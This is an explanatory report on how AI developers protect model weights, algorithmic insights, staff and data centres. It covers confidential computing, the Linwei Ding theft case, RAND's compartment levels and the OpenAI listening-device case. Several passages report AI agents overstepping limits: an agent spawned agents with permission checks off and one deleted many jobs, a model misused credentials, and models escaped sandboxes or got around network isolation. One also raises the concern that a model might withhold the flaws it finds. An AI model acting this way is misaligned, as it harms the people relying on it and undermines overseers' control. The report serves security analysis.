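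They also depend on the records being complete. The August commentary describes a case from Anthropic's report in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

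A second case lasted much longer. For nearly a year, a setting that switched off the filters against biological misuse for outside data-labelling vendors also switched off the records of what those filters would have flagged. Neither case involved stolen weights, and both concerned the monitoring of AI use, which is separate from the monitoring of access to weights. But the cases show a risk that applies to both kinds of monitoring. When a system stops recording something, the log looks the same as if nothing had happened, so an alarm triggered by unusual entries does not go off. A developer therefore needs a separate check that the expected records are still arriving.

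### AI agents inside the protected systems

Anthropic's published controls mostly describe a human employee with a laptop and a security key, but AI agents are increasingly doing the work. In the Mythos Preview document, Anthropic repeats its ten controls and warns that it sometimes gives the model access to fairly sensitive internal systems, which makes a leak of confidential data more likely. Anthropic redacted some of the text attached to this warning.

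The February *Risk Report* raises a concern at a lower level of access. Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials or software features in ways the user had not intended. An agent that uses a credential this way to finish a task may not be trying to steal anything, but it gets past the same checks that a thief would have to pass.

Some controls carry over well to agents. Egress limits and network segmentation apply to all traffic, whether a person or an agent started it. Other controls were designed around people. A hardware key proves that someone holds a particular object, but after an employee has used it, an agent in the same session may have the employee's permissions. Under two-party authorisation, the approver judges a person's reason for wanting access, but an agent may then take many steps that neither person foresaw.

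During training and testing, Anthropic runs its models' actions inside sandboxes, restricted environments that should not have general access to its computing clusters. It acknowledged that these were sometimes misconfigured in ways that could let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape. It has started using the model to look for such weaknesses. This will probably uncover real flaws, but Anthropic notes that its confidence depends on the model not deliberately withholding what it finds.

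### Weights on partners' machines

The engineer's request stayed within systems that Anthropic controls, but the model weights are also held outside those systems. In February 2026, Anthropic was using the commercial clouds of its three partners, as well as Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds for versions of its models that serve American national security users.

Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including strong authentication, code review by several people, separation between systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. Partners must also verify the integrity of what they run, which matters for tampering as well as theft.

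Anthropic can require these measures by contract and have them audited, but it does not run the partner's machines. A cloud company issues its own administrators' permissions, and those administrators might never go through the login and approval system that Anthropic built for its own staff. The number of such administrators and sites is also growing. According to the August commentary, Anthropic expects protection to become harder as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is at different stages of development.

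### Confidential computing

Confidential computing reduces reliance on whoever operates the machine. RAND includes it from SL4. It is not among Anthropic's ten listed controls, but that list covers only the most notable ones.

Ordinary encryption doesn't protect a model's weights while it is running, because the hardware has to compute with the decrypted weights. On a normal server, anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software beneath it that divides the machine among customers) can read the weights from memory.

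With confidential computing, the processor sets aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory with a key that other software on the machine can't obtain. The program inside works as usual. The cloud operator can start or stop it, but an administrator who looks at its memory sees only encrypted data.

The developer still needs evidence that a distant machine has really created such an area and is running the right software in it. The processor supplies this evidence through attestation, which works in several steps:

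1. The processor computes a measurement, a short digital fingerprint, of the software that it has loaded into the protected area.
2. It signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the measurement with those of the software it has approved.
4. If everything matches, the developer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected area can use.

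If someone alters the serving software even slightly, the measurement changes and the server does not release the key. A stolen copy of the encrypted files is useless unless the thief also gets the key.

A proposed open standard applies this idea to models running on customers' own machines. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* gives the example of a company that wants an agent to answer questions about its sensitive internal records while keeping those records on its own equipment. The model's provider wants only an approved serving program to be able to use the weights. A file called a Weight Custody Manifest sets out the conditions for releasing the weights. The machine has to meet these before the agent's first request, and the arrangement has to keep working when software changes or an authorisation expires.

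The standard is still far from proven. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, noted that the public demonstration by OPAQUE, the company behind the standard, used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The demonstration therefore shows how the rules would work, but not that the underlying hardware is secure.

Another, more general limit of attestation is that it identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets it give out the weights, the processor will still protect and attest that program.

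### Why the hardware is not enough yet

Frontier models run mainly on accelerators, but a program on the host's main processor usually loads the weights, sends work to the accelerator and collects the results. Keeping the weights confidential throughout therefore requires a protected area on the main processor, a confidential mode on the accelerator and an encrypted connection between them. The developer also has to check attestations from both chips and trust their built-in software. A serious flaw on the host side can expose the weights even if the accelerator works as intended.

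Large models make this harder because they run across several accelerators that constantly exchange data. The connections between accelerators also need protection, and encrypting so much traffic can slow the system down. Even a small slowdown noticeably raises costs for a developer that pays for thousands of accelerators.

Manufacturers design confidential computing mainly to protect against hostile software. Their guarantees generally exclude an attacker who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. This is a large exclusion for weights in somebody else's data centre, because the people who work there have the best chance of reaching the hardware. Confidential computing protects well against an administrator using the normal management tools, but the developer also needs guards, locked cages and tamper-resistant equipment to protect against a technician with physical access and enough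 time.

### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic's lists name the controls but include few of the settings that determine their strength. Besides the egress cap, an outsider would want to know how many people can request access to weights, how often approvers refuse and how many exceptions remain. RAND suggests figures for some of these at SL3, so knowing a company's figures would help to place it on RAND's scale.

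In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles". That is just above RAND's 5 per cent mark for SL3, though the share might fall short if RAND's figure excluded the adjacent roles.

Anthropic has also withheld some of its own caveats. In February it marked a redaction on one of the ten controls, two-party authorisation, citing public safety. The Mythos Preview document has a redaction in the same place but cites intellectual property protection. By August, according to the commentary, Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among the changes to its policy since the previous edition.

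The rise from one to six could mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, or that it wrote a more candid assessment and then had more to remove. Anthropic has good reason to keep such details from attackers, but without them a public reader can't tell whether a caveat concerns a few old laptops or a large part of the system. The list is therefore best read as a description of what Anthropic has installed, with little evidence about how completely those measures work.

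Anthropic reported that third-party audits of its first ASL-3 design led to "important suggestions" for improvement, and it hires specialists to attack its systems. It also holds several general security certifications, which show that an auditor has examined how the company manages security but do not test whether a particular class of attacker could steal the weights.

Comparing developers is even harder because their statements often cover different things. OpenAI's 2023 statement covered who held copies of its unreleased weights (only OpenAI and Microsoft), while Anthropic's lists cover the checks around its copies, which are spread across more cloud partners. Fewer holders mean fewer places to defend, but weaker controls in those places could cancel that advantage. OpenAI's statement is also three years old, so it can't show who holds the company's weights today.

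OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported failures of network separation during testing. OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, whereas Anthropic attributed its three July cases to a misconfigured outside environment. The first kind of failure is harder to fix. A developer can correct a wrong setting once it knows about it, but when a model can defeat a working barrier, the developer needs a stronger one and has to keep strengthening it as models improve.

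## Insider risk, vetting and compartments

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard does not commit the company to stopping an employee who already has legitimate access to the model weights. Every developer has some version of this problem, because people have to work on the models and learn how they are made in the process. An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, by choice or under pressure. Carelessness can do the same damage, so developers usually plan for it alongside deliberate theft.

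### Who the insider might be

Many employees who leak something mean no harm. An engineer may explain too much about a training method over dinner at a conference, or work on a confidential design next to a stranger on a train. Security training and defaults that make some mistakes impossible, such as blocking memory sticks, help prevent these leaks but barely slow down someone who wants to steal.

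A malicious employee may want money or material for a rival company, and has had months to learn how the employer's defences work. The useful controls are to require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, record who opens which files, and promptly remove access when someone resigns.

Employees under foreign pressure are harder to spot in advance. They may have been honest for years before an intelligence service offers a bribe or threatens to reveal a secret, so a background check at hiring can't detect the problem. The developer needs staff to report such approaches early, which they are more likely to do if they expect to be helped rather than fired.

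The best time to stop job applicants who use false identities is before they start work, when the developer can check identity documents, meet candidates in person and confirm their work history. But a state can also send someone with a real name and a real degree, who would pass an identity check. Once that person is hired, the developer has to rely on the controls it uses against any other malicious employee.

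### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Court records describe one insider case in unusual detail. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment covers model weights.

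Official figures for the theft have changed over time. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files. After the trial, the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the stolen material at more than 2,000 pages. The Wire China, a news magazine, reported that Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages in all, most of which prosecutors did not claim as trade secrets.

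Less than a month after the uploads began, a Beijing start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. According to one of its documents, the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Ding did not tell Google about either company.

Google already had many of the usual controls. It logged certain transfers out of its network, restricted network access for employees travelling to China, and limited the most sensitive files to staff whose work involved them. Ding's work involved those files, so the limit did not keep him out. Google also compared where employees used their badges to open doors with where their accounts connected to the network.

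In December 2023, an intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days when he was in China. According to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that it was not unusual for colleagues to swipe each other's badges after Google ordered staff back to the office.

Google's security team noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all copies, and the investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

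Ding resigned on 26 December. A few days later, someone outside Google told the company that he had appeared as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Google then suspended his access, searched his past activity and found the uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

At the trial, Google's security staff explained why they had missed the theft. Their software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day, and Ding's way of copying the files had removed details that the software relied on. At that volume, a rule that wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would give investigators 60 false alarms a day. But volume doesn't explain the missed chance on 8 December. By then Google was investigating one employee and could have searched his history, as it did three weeks later.

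A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

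In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

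Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them, so the case is not a proven example of state espionage. It is better evidence about detection, because Google needed 19 months and an outside tip to discover the first uploads by a disorganised thief. A more disciplined thief could presumably go undetected for longer.

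Better logging would not solve every problem that came up at the trial. When the Beijing start-up's chairman asked whether Google's internal material was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. His employment agreement was much stricter, but a company cannot search a former employee's memory to enforce it.

### How know-how leaks

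RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, deals with this kind of loss. The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. They also conducted follow-up interviews and searched the published literature.

The experts gave yes-or-no judgments on whether each class of attacker could use each attack vector and whether defenders could do much about it. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find security levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary. These scores mostly reflect how many experts thought an attack feasible, not how likely it is to succeed. With only 20 experts, a score could also change noticeably if a few of them changed their minds.

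The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Most carry over directly, but six are new:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation
- knowledge that former employees take with them
- surveillance from outside the workplace
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away

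These matter here because a person can overhear, read or remember a valuable idea, although most of them would be nearly useless for stealing a multi-terabyte file.

Experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every attacker class, including amateurs (OC1). In RAND's 2024 study of weights, by contrast, planting a job candidate was out of reach for most attackers below the state level. Amateurs are still unlikely to run a blackmail operation, but they can talk to an employee at a party, trick someone into revealing a password or meet a former employee who talks too freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the methods open to everyone work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so attackers need little skill to use them.

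Some insights are easier to protect than others. A training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a trick that fits in a few sentences, and an idea known to five researchers is safer than one that every engineer needs. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. They also note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers them, while others may stay valuable for years.

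### Dividing information into compartments

A developer can protect weights by keeping them on a few servers and limiting how fast data leaves, but these measures don't work for ideas that its researchers need to discuss. RAND therefore makes compartments the central defence for those ideas. A compartment is a set of people, files and systems around one body of sensitive work, closed to everyone else in the company.

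Suppose a developer has made three important discoveries: how to clean training data, how to arrange a network's layers and how to train a model after its main run. A careless, bribed or planted employee can leak all three if everyone knows them, but usually only one if separate groups hold them. This separation is useful against every kind of insider because the company doesn't have to work out who is dishonest.

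RAND proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same attacker classes as its security levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the corresponding level for weights. The main additions for compartments and staff are as follows.

| Level | How the company divides information | Rules for staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | No major additions to the rules for weights |
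| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with member lists, code words and separate confidentiality agreements | Screening of new hires, software that looks for unusual behaviour, spot checks, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, with an independent security assessment of each | Reporting of relationships, travel rules, review of publications, compulsory holidays, screening on leaving secure areas |
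| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments, which also have separate suppliers | Government-style clearance, no remote work, tighter travel limits, living quarters on site |

During a compulsory holiday, a colleague takes over the absent person's work and may notice something that person had been hiding. ISL4 also includes "canary traps", pieces of deliberate misinformation given to different people in slightly different versions so that the company can trace a leak to its source. But researchers need to trust what their colleagues tell them, so a company would have to keep false information well away from real technical work.

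Compartments defined only by policy are easy to cross. At ISL4, the operating system or the software beneath it enforces the boundaries, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read files in another. RAND expects this to contain a foreign agent who has already been hired, though it concedes that such a person would still be hard to find.

AI tools can undo compartmentalisation. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may use one team's material to answer another team's question. This can happen without anyone intending a leak, and the employee who reads the answer may not realise where it came from. A developer therefore has to give the assistant no more access than the person using it has. ISL4 goes further and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside machines, which would severely restrict any company that relies on another developer's tools.

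A developer can choose different levels for different assets. It could aim for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target. RAND lets companies decide which insights deserve protection, so a company could reach a high level by classifying very little as sensitive.

### What developers do about their own staff

OpenAI has introduced a form of compartment it calls "information tenting". Futurism, citing a *Financial Times* report, said the company had cut the number of employees with access to sensitive work, such as algorithms and new products, and limited where they could discuss it.

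In November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and kept "tented spaces" in its offices (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on the company's board. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

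Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching for threats among its own staff. Since 2025 a council has also advised the company on national security. Its members include David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA, and Roy Blunt, who used to be a US senator. Council members can offer experience and contacts but don't carry out daily monitoring. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it also had strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

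Anthropic told investors in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, before its stock-market listing in November, that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Securities filings often list dangers that may never happen, but Anthropic said these attempts had already taken place. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure people after they joined. The passages that Constantin relays don't give the number of attempts, identify the people behind them or show whether any applicant got a job.

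Prosecutors said that when Ding applied to a Chinese start-up programme, he named a Google vice-president as a referee and gave an email address for the referee that he had created himself. The vice-president had never met him. Recruiters can guard against this by finding a referee's contact details independently instead of using those on the application.

These accounts describe people and job titles more than results. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach their targets, which few technology companies could learn on their own. But hiring them doesn't show that a company's compartments keep information from people outside them, or that its monitoring would catch a patient thief. OpenAI's project groups seem to fall between ISL2 and ISL3. An outsider would need to know whether software enforces the boundaries, how many people belong to each group and how often the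 company grants exceptions to place them more exactly.

### What compartments do to research

An AI researcher improving a training method may need to know how a colleague prepared the data, and two teams that can't talk may spend months solving the same problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at ISL3 and to change how a company works at ISL4 and ISL5. They single out the ISL5 ban on belonging to two top compartments as especially hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine work from several areas.

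The experts generally agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost for a particular company. That probably depends on how long a secret will last. A strict compartment makes little sense for a trick that competitors will find next month, because it could delay the developer's own research by more than the lead it was protecting.

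Compartments also reduce the number of people who can check a piece of work. A researcher outside the group who might have recognised a mistake, or a dangerous ability in a new model, never sees it. Safety staff therefore need access to many compartments, which makes them valuable targets for spies and puts them under the strictest secrecy rules.

### Vetting and nationality

US law restricts hiring decisions based on national origin and, in many cases, citizenship, with exceptions for some national security work, so a private developer can't simply copy the government's clearance system. These restrictions matter when worry about Chinese espionage could lead a company to treat employees from China as suspects.

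The US government's own record is a reason for caution. Under its China Initiative, the Justice Department prosecuted a series of academics of Chinese origin, and most of those cases failed, according to The Wire China. Rights groups criticised the initiative, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. At Ding's trial, prosecutors made a point of telling the jury that starting a business in China, or wanting China to succeed, was not a crime.

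Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. If a company had 2,000 employees from a country of concern, and two of them secretly worked for that country's intelligence service, restricting the whole group would penalise 1,998 innocent people and do nothing about a colleague born elsewhere who had accepted a bribe. Some of the 1,998 might take their know-how to a competitor. Basing vetting on access, with the same checks for everyone who joins a given compartment, is fairer and probably more effective.

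### Secrecy and safety concerns

The rules that stop employees from passing secrets to a rival can also stop them from warning outsiders that a model is dangerous. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell these two kinds of disclosure apart. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks".

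OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

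Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. An outsider can't easily settle the matter, because they would have to see the information OpenAI wants to protect to judge how serious the breach was. But the effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, so the evaluator will know less about the model.

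RAND places protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, below the level where formal compartments begin, so staff at a company that follows its framework should have a safe way to report concerns before the stricter secrecy rules take effect. A developer could also agree in writing, before an evaluation starts, what its staff may share with the evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. The person who decides should not be a manager whose product the answer would delay.

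## Physical security of offices, staff and data centres

Compartmentalisation restricts a secret to approved people, but anyone close enough to a meeting can overhear it. People inside the building can also bypass many of the network controls that protect model weights. Login systems don't record a visitor reading an engineer's screen, and network egress limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk in a bag. Someone with physical access to a server may be able to attach equipment to it, and makers of confidential-computing chips generally exclude such attacks from their guarantees. Access to the power supply is enough to shut down a service without a password.

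A physical intruder can only be in one building at a time and may get caught, whereas a hacker abroad can try many companies at little personal risk. Much of physical security therefore concerns people who already have a reason to be inside, such as employees, contractors, cleaners and guests.

### Dividing up an office

Offices have to admit people who don't know the company's secrets, including customers, job candidates and most employees. Companies therefore divide the building into zones. Guests stay near the entrance, staff badges open the ordinary work areas, and only a short list of people can enter the most sensitive rooms.

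OpenAI has turnstiles and puts its private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to the *Financial Times* report that Constantin relayed. A turnstile lets in one person per badge, so nobody can follow a colleague through an open door. A fingerprint reader would have stopped the intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while Ding was in China, but a turnstile would not, because it doesn't check who is holding the badge. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described fingerprint scans at OpenAI, along with research areas kept offline.

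Meta's closed building for its Superintelligence Lab is easier to guard than a floor of a shared building would be, because nobody has to walk through it to get elsewhere. But anyone outside can watch who goes in, and so can more easily identify the people who work on the company's most valuable projects.

Most of these details come from unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed the newspaper's earlier report that OpenAI sped up its changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Distillation of this kind requires only access to the product, so office controls such as fingerprint readers don't prevent it. These controls are useful against other kinds of theft, but the DeepSeek episode isn't evidence that anything leaked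 from OpenAI's offices.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The main facts come from a criminal complaint and a company statement, which the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had found a "sophisticated recording device", told the FBI and fired an employee. It said it had used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it.

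FBI agents arrested the employee, an engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to begin in January, according to 凤凰网科技's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage.

The complaint alleges that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one after finding the device. That camera allegedly filmed him entering and checking behind the television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captions an image from 5 October as showing him planting the device, but OpenAI had found it five days earlier, so the complaint's description is more plausible. The complaint also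 says that he left a bag in another room, with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside it.

Nobody has publicly established why the device was there or who was meant to hear the recordings. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that prosecutors pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family when they argued against bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody in October because he might flee. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bond in full.

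Judge Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond in November. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." His remark describes the evidence at a bail hearing and doesn't settle whether Alfozan planted the device. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They then asked the court to take him back into custody, and a hearing was set for 3 December.

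OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the company's files, but the statement doesn't cover what a recorder in a meeting room could capture, such as executives discussing launch dates, unfixed weaknesses or algorithmic insights. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, says the device's contents were encrypted. The public therefore can't tell how much it recorded.

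OpenAI believes the device had been in place for only about two days, whereas Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. It isn't clear whether staff looked behind the television as part of a planned search or by luck. If the complaint is right, only people on a list were allowed into the room, but the door didn't keep others out. A door that opened only for people on the list would have made the alleged visits harder. Regular searches for hidden devices are still necessary, because someone on the list could also plant one.

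According to the complaint, Alfozan had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Employees need this information to book a room, but most don't need to know when executives meet. A company can easily hide executives' meetings from their view.

### Attacks and threats against people

Some attackers target a company's people and buildings rather than its secrets. On 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, the same man allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to the federal complaint, he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and had written about AI and "our impending extinction" (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail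 attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was injured. San Francisco prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that he tried to set the headquarters on fire, while OPB describes only a threat there.

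2 News' *OpenAI Fire Arrest* (2026) reports that the attempted-murder charges also cover a security guard at the house and that, according to court documents, the suspect had a list of other AI executives. Ordinary employees can also be at risk, since they are easier to reach than a chief executive with guards. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside its offices after an alleged threat against the company.

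Spies may also follow staff for information. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Someone who knows where an engineer goes after work has more chances to overhear a conversation, steal a laptop or pressure the engineer. A company can guard against both spies and violent attackers by keeping personal details out of public view, giving employees somewhere to report being followed, and warning other companies when a suspect's list includes their staff.

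Companies disclose little about how they protect people. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it takes protecting its "technology, data and people" seriously, but did not describe its measures. Companies listed in the United States generally have to report spending on personal security for their top executives as part of those executives' pay. These reports disclose the amount spent on a few people and contain almost no information about the safety of other staff, such as receptionists and researchers.

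### Guarding the machines

At a data centre, the attacker targets the machines. A large site usually has a fence and a staffed gate, then an entrance where guards check identities, then locked halls. The servers stand in tall cabinets called racks, which can have their own locks to stop a technician repairing one customer's equipment from opening another's.

Locks don't stop people who are authorised to have the key, so operators also use tamper evidence, such as seals that break visibly and sensors that record when someone opens a server's case. Operators can then inspect an opened machine before trusting it with weights again, although these measures don't prevent the opening itself. They complement attestation, which may not detect extra equipment attached to a server. Seals are only useful if somebody checks them, which is a lot of work in a hall with thousands of servers.

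Measures against theft often do little against sabotage, and some make it harder to recover from.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, guards and locked racks | Keep most people away from the machines | Keep most people out, but can't stop an attack from the air |
| Searches of people leaving | Can catch a stolen disk | Little effect |
| Encrypting disks and destroying old ones on site | Makes a stolen or discarded disk useless | None |
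| Seals and case sensors | Can reveal added equipment that copies data | Can reveal replaced or damaged parts |
| Backup power and cooling | None | Keep the site running after some failures |
| A second site with the same model | Gives thieves another place to try | Keeps the service running if the first site fails |

Whether to use a second site is the hardest of these choices, because RAND advises developers to keep copies of the weights in a few closely monitored systems, while a reliable service needs copies in several places. A developer with an unreleased research model can keep fewer copies and accept the risk of an outage, but it probably can't do so after launch, when customers depend on the model.

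### Power, cooling and attacks on buildings

A saboteur can disable accelerators without reaching them by cutting off their power or cooling. These chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site that loses its cooling soon has to shut them down even if the power is still on. Batteries can keep servers running while backup generators start, but the cooling system needs backup power too. The guarded area therefore has to include the power and cooling equipment as well as the server halls.

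The harm from an outage depends on what the machines are doing. During training, developers regularly save the state of the model. If they save it every hour, a sudden loss of power destroys at most an hour of work, although the run then has to wait for repairs or move elsewhere. A public service has to keep running. If a developer serves a model from three equal sites and each is 60 per cent busy, two can take over the work of a failed third and will be 90 per cent busy. If each is 80 per cent busy, the remaining two can handle only five-sixths of the requests. Accelerators are expensive, so developers have a strong reason to keep them busy rather than pay for spare ones.

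War has already damaged commercial data centres. In early March 2026, during Iran's attacks on Gulf states, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage. Customers in the region lost access to some cloud services, and Amazon advised them to move their work elsewhere.

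These were general-purpose cloud sites, and the strikes are not evidence of an attempt to damage a particular AI model. They do show that locks and guards cannot stop a drone. Cloud companies group several data centres in a region so that one can take over from another, but this works less well when an attack hits more than one. A developer that needs to keep its service running through a war must have enough capacity in another part of the world.

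Thiergart warned that covert sabotage may be very hard to detect and may at first have only a gradual effect, wasting a developer's resources while its models underperform. Accelerators often fail without sabotage, so staff could easily mistake deliberate damage for ordinary faults. A developer can look for patterns, such as one group of machines failing much more often than identical machines elsewhere, and have both its security and repair teams investigate them.

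### Buildings that belong to someone else

Many developers rent much of their computing capacity, as Anthropic does from its three cloud partners, and a cloud company may rent space from a specialist landlord. The guards at a data centre may therefore work for a contractor the developer has never dealt with. The building's owner decides who gets a badge, keeps the camera recordings and is the first to learn of a break-in.

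A developer can write requirements into the contract, such as a locked area of its own, a list of everyone who can enter, the right to inspect the site and prompt notice of any incident. It has less power to enforce them, because a threat to leave isn't very convincing when accelerators are scarce and moving a large service takes time. An inspection also shows only how the site worked on the day of the visit.

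Renting a data centre isn't always less secure than running one, though. Large cloud companies have guarded data centres for banks and governments for many years, and a young AI company would probably do worse at first if it ran its own. But a developer that rents depends on work it can't see. Thiergart argued in a talk that the highest level of security would need AI companies, large cloud providers and the government to work together. Thiergart also dismissed the idea of moving engineers to the data centres, because hardly any would agree to live in the desert. Most engineers will keep connecting to the machines from offices elsewhere, so the developer and its landlords have to protect both the offices and the data centres.

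### How much companies publish

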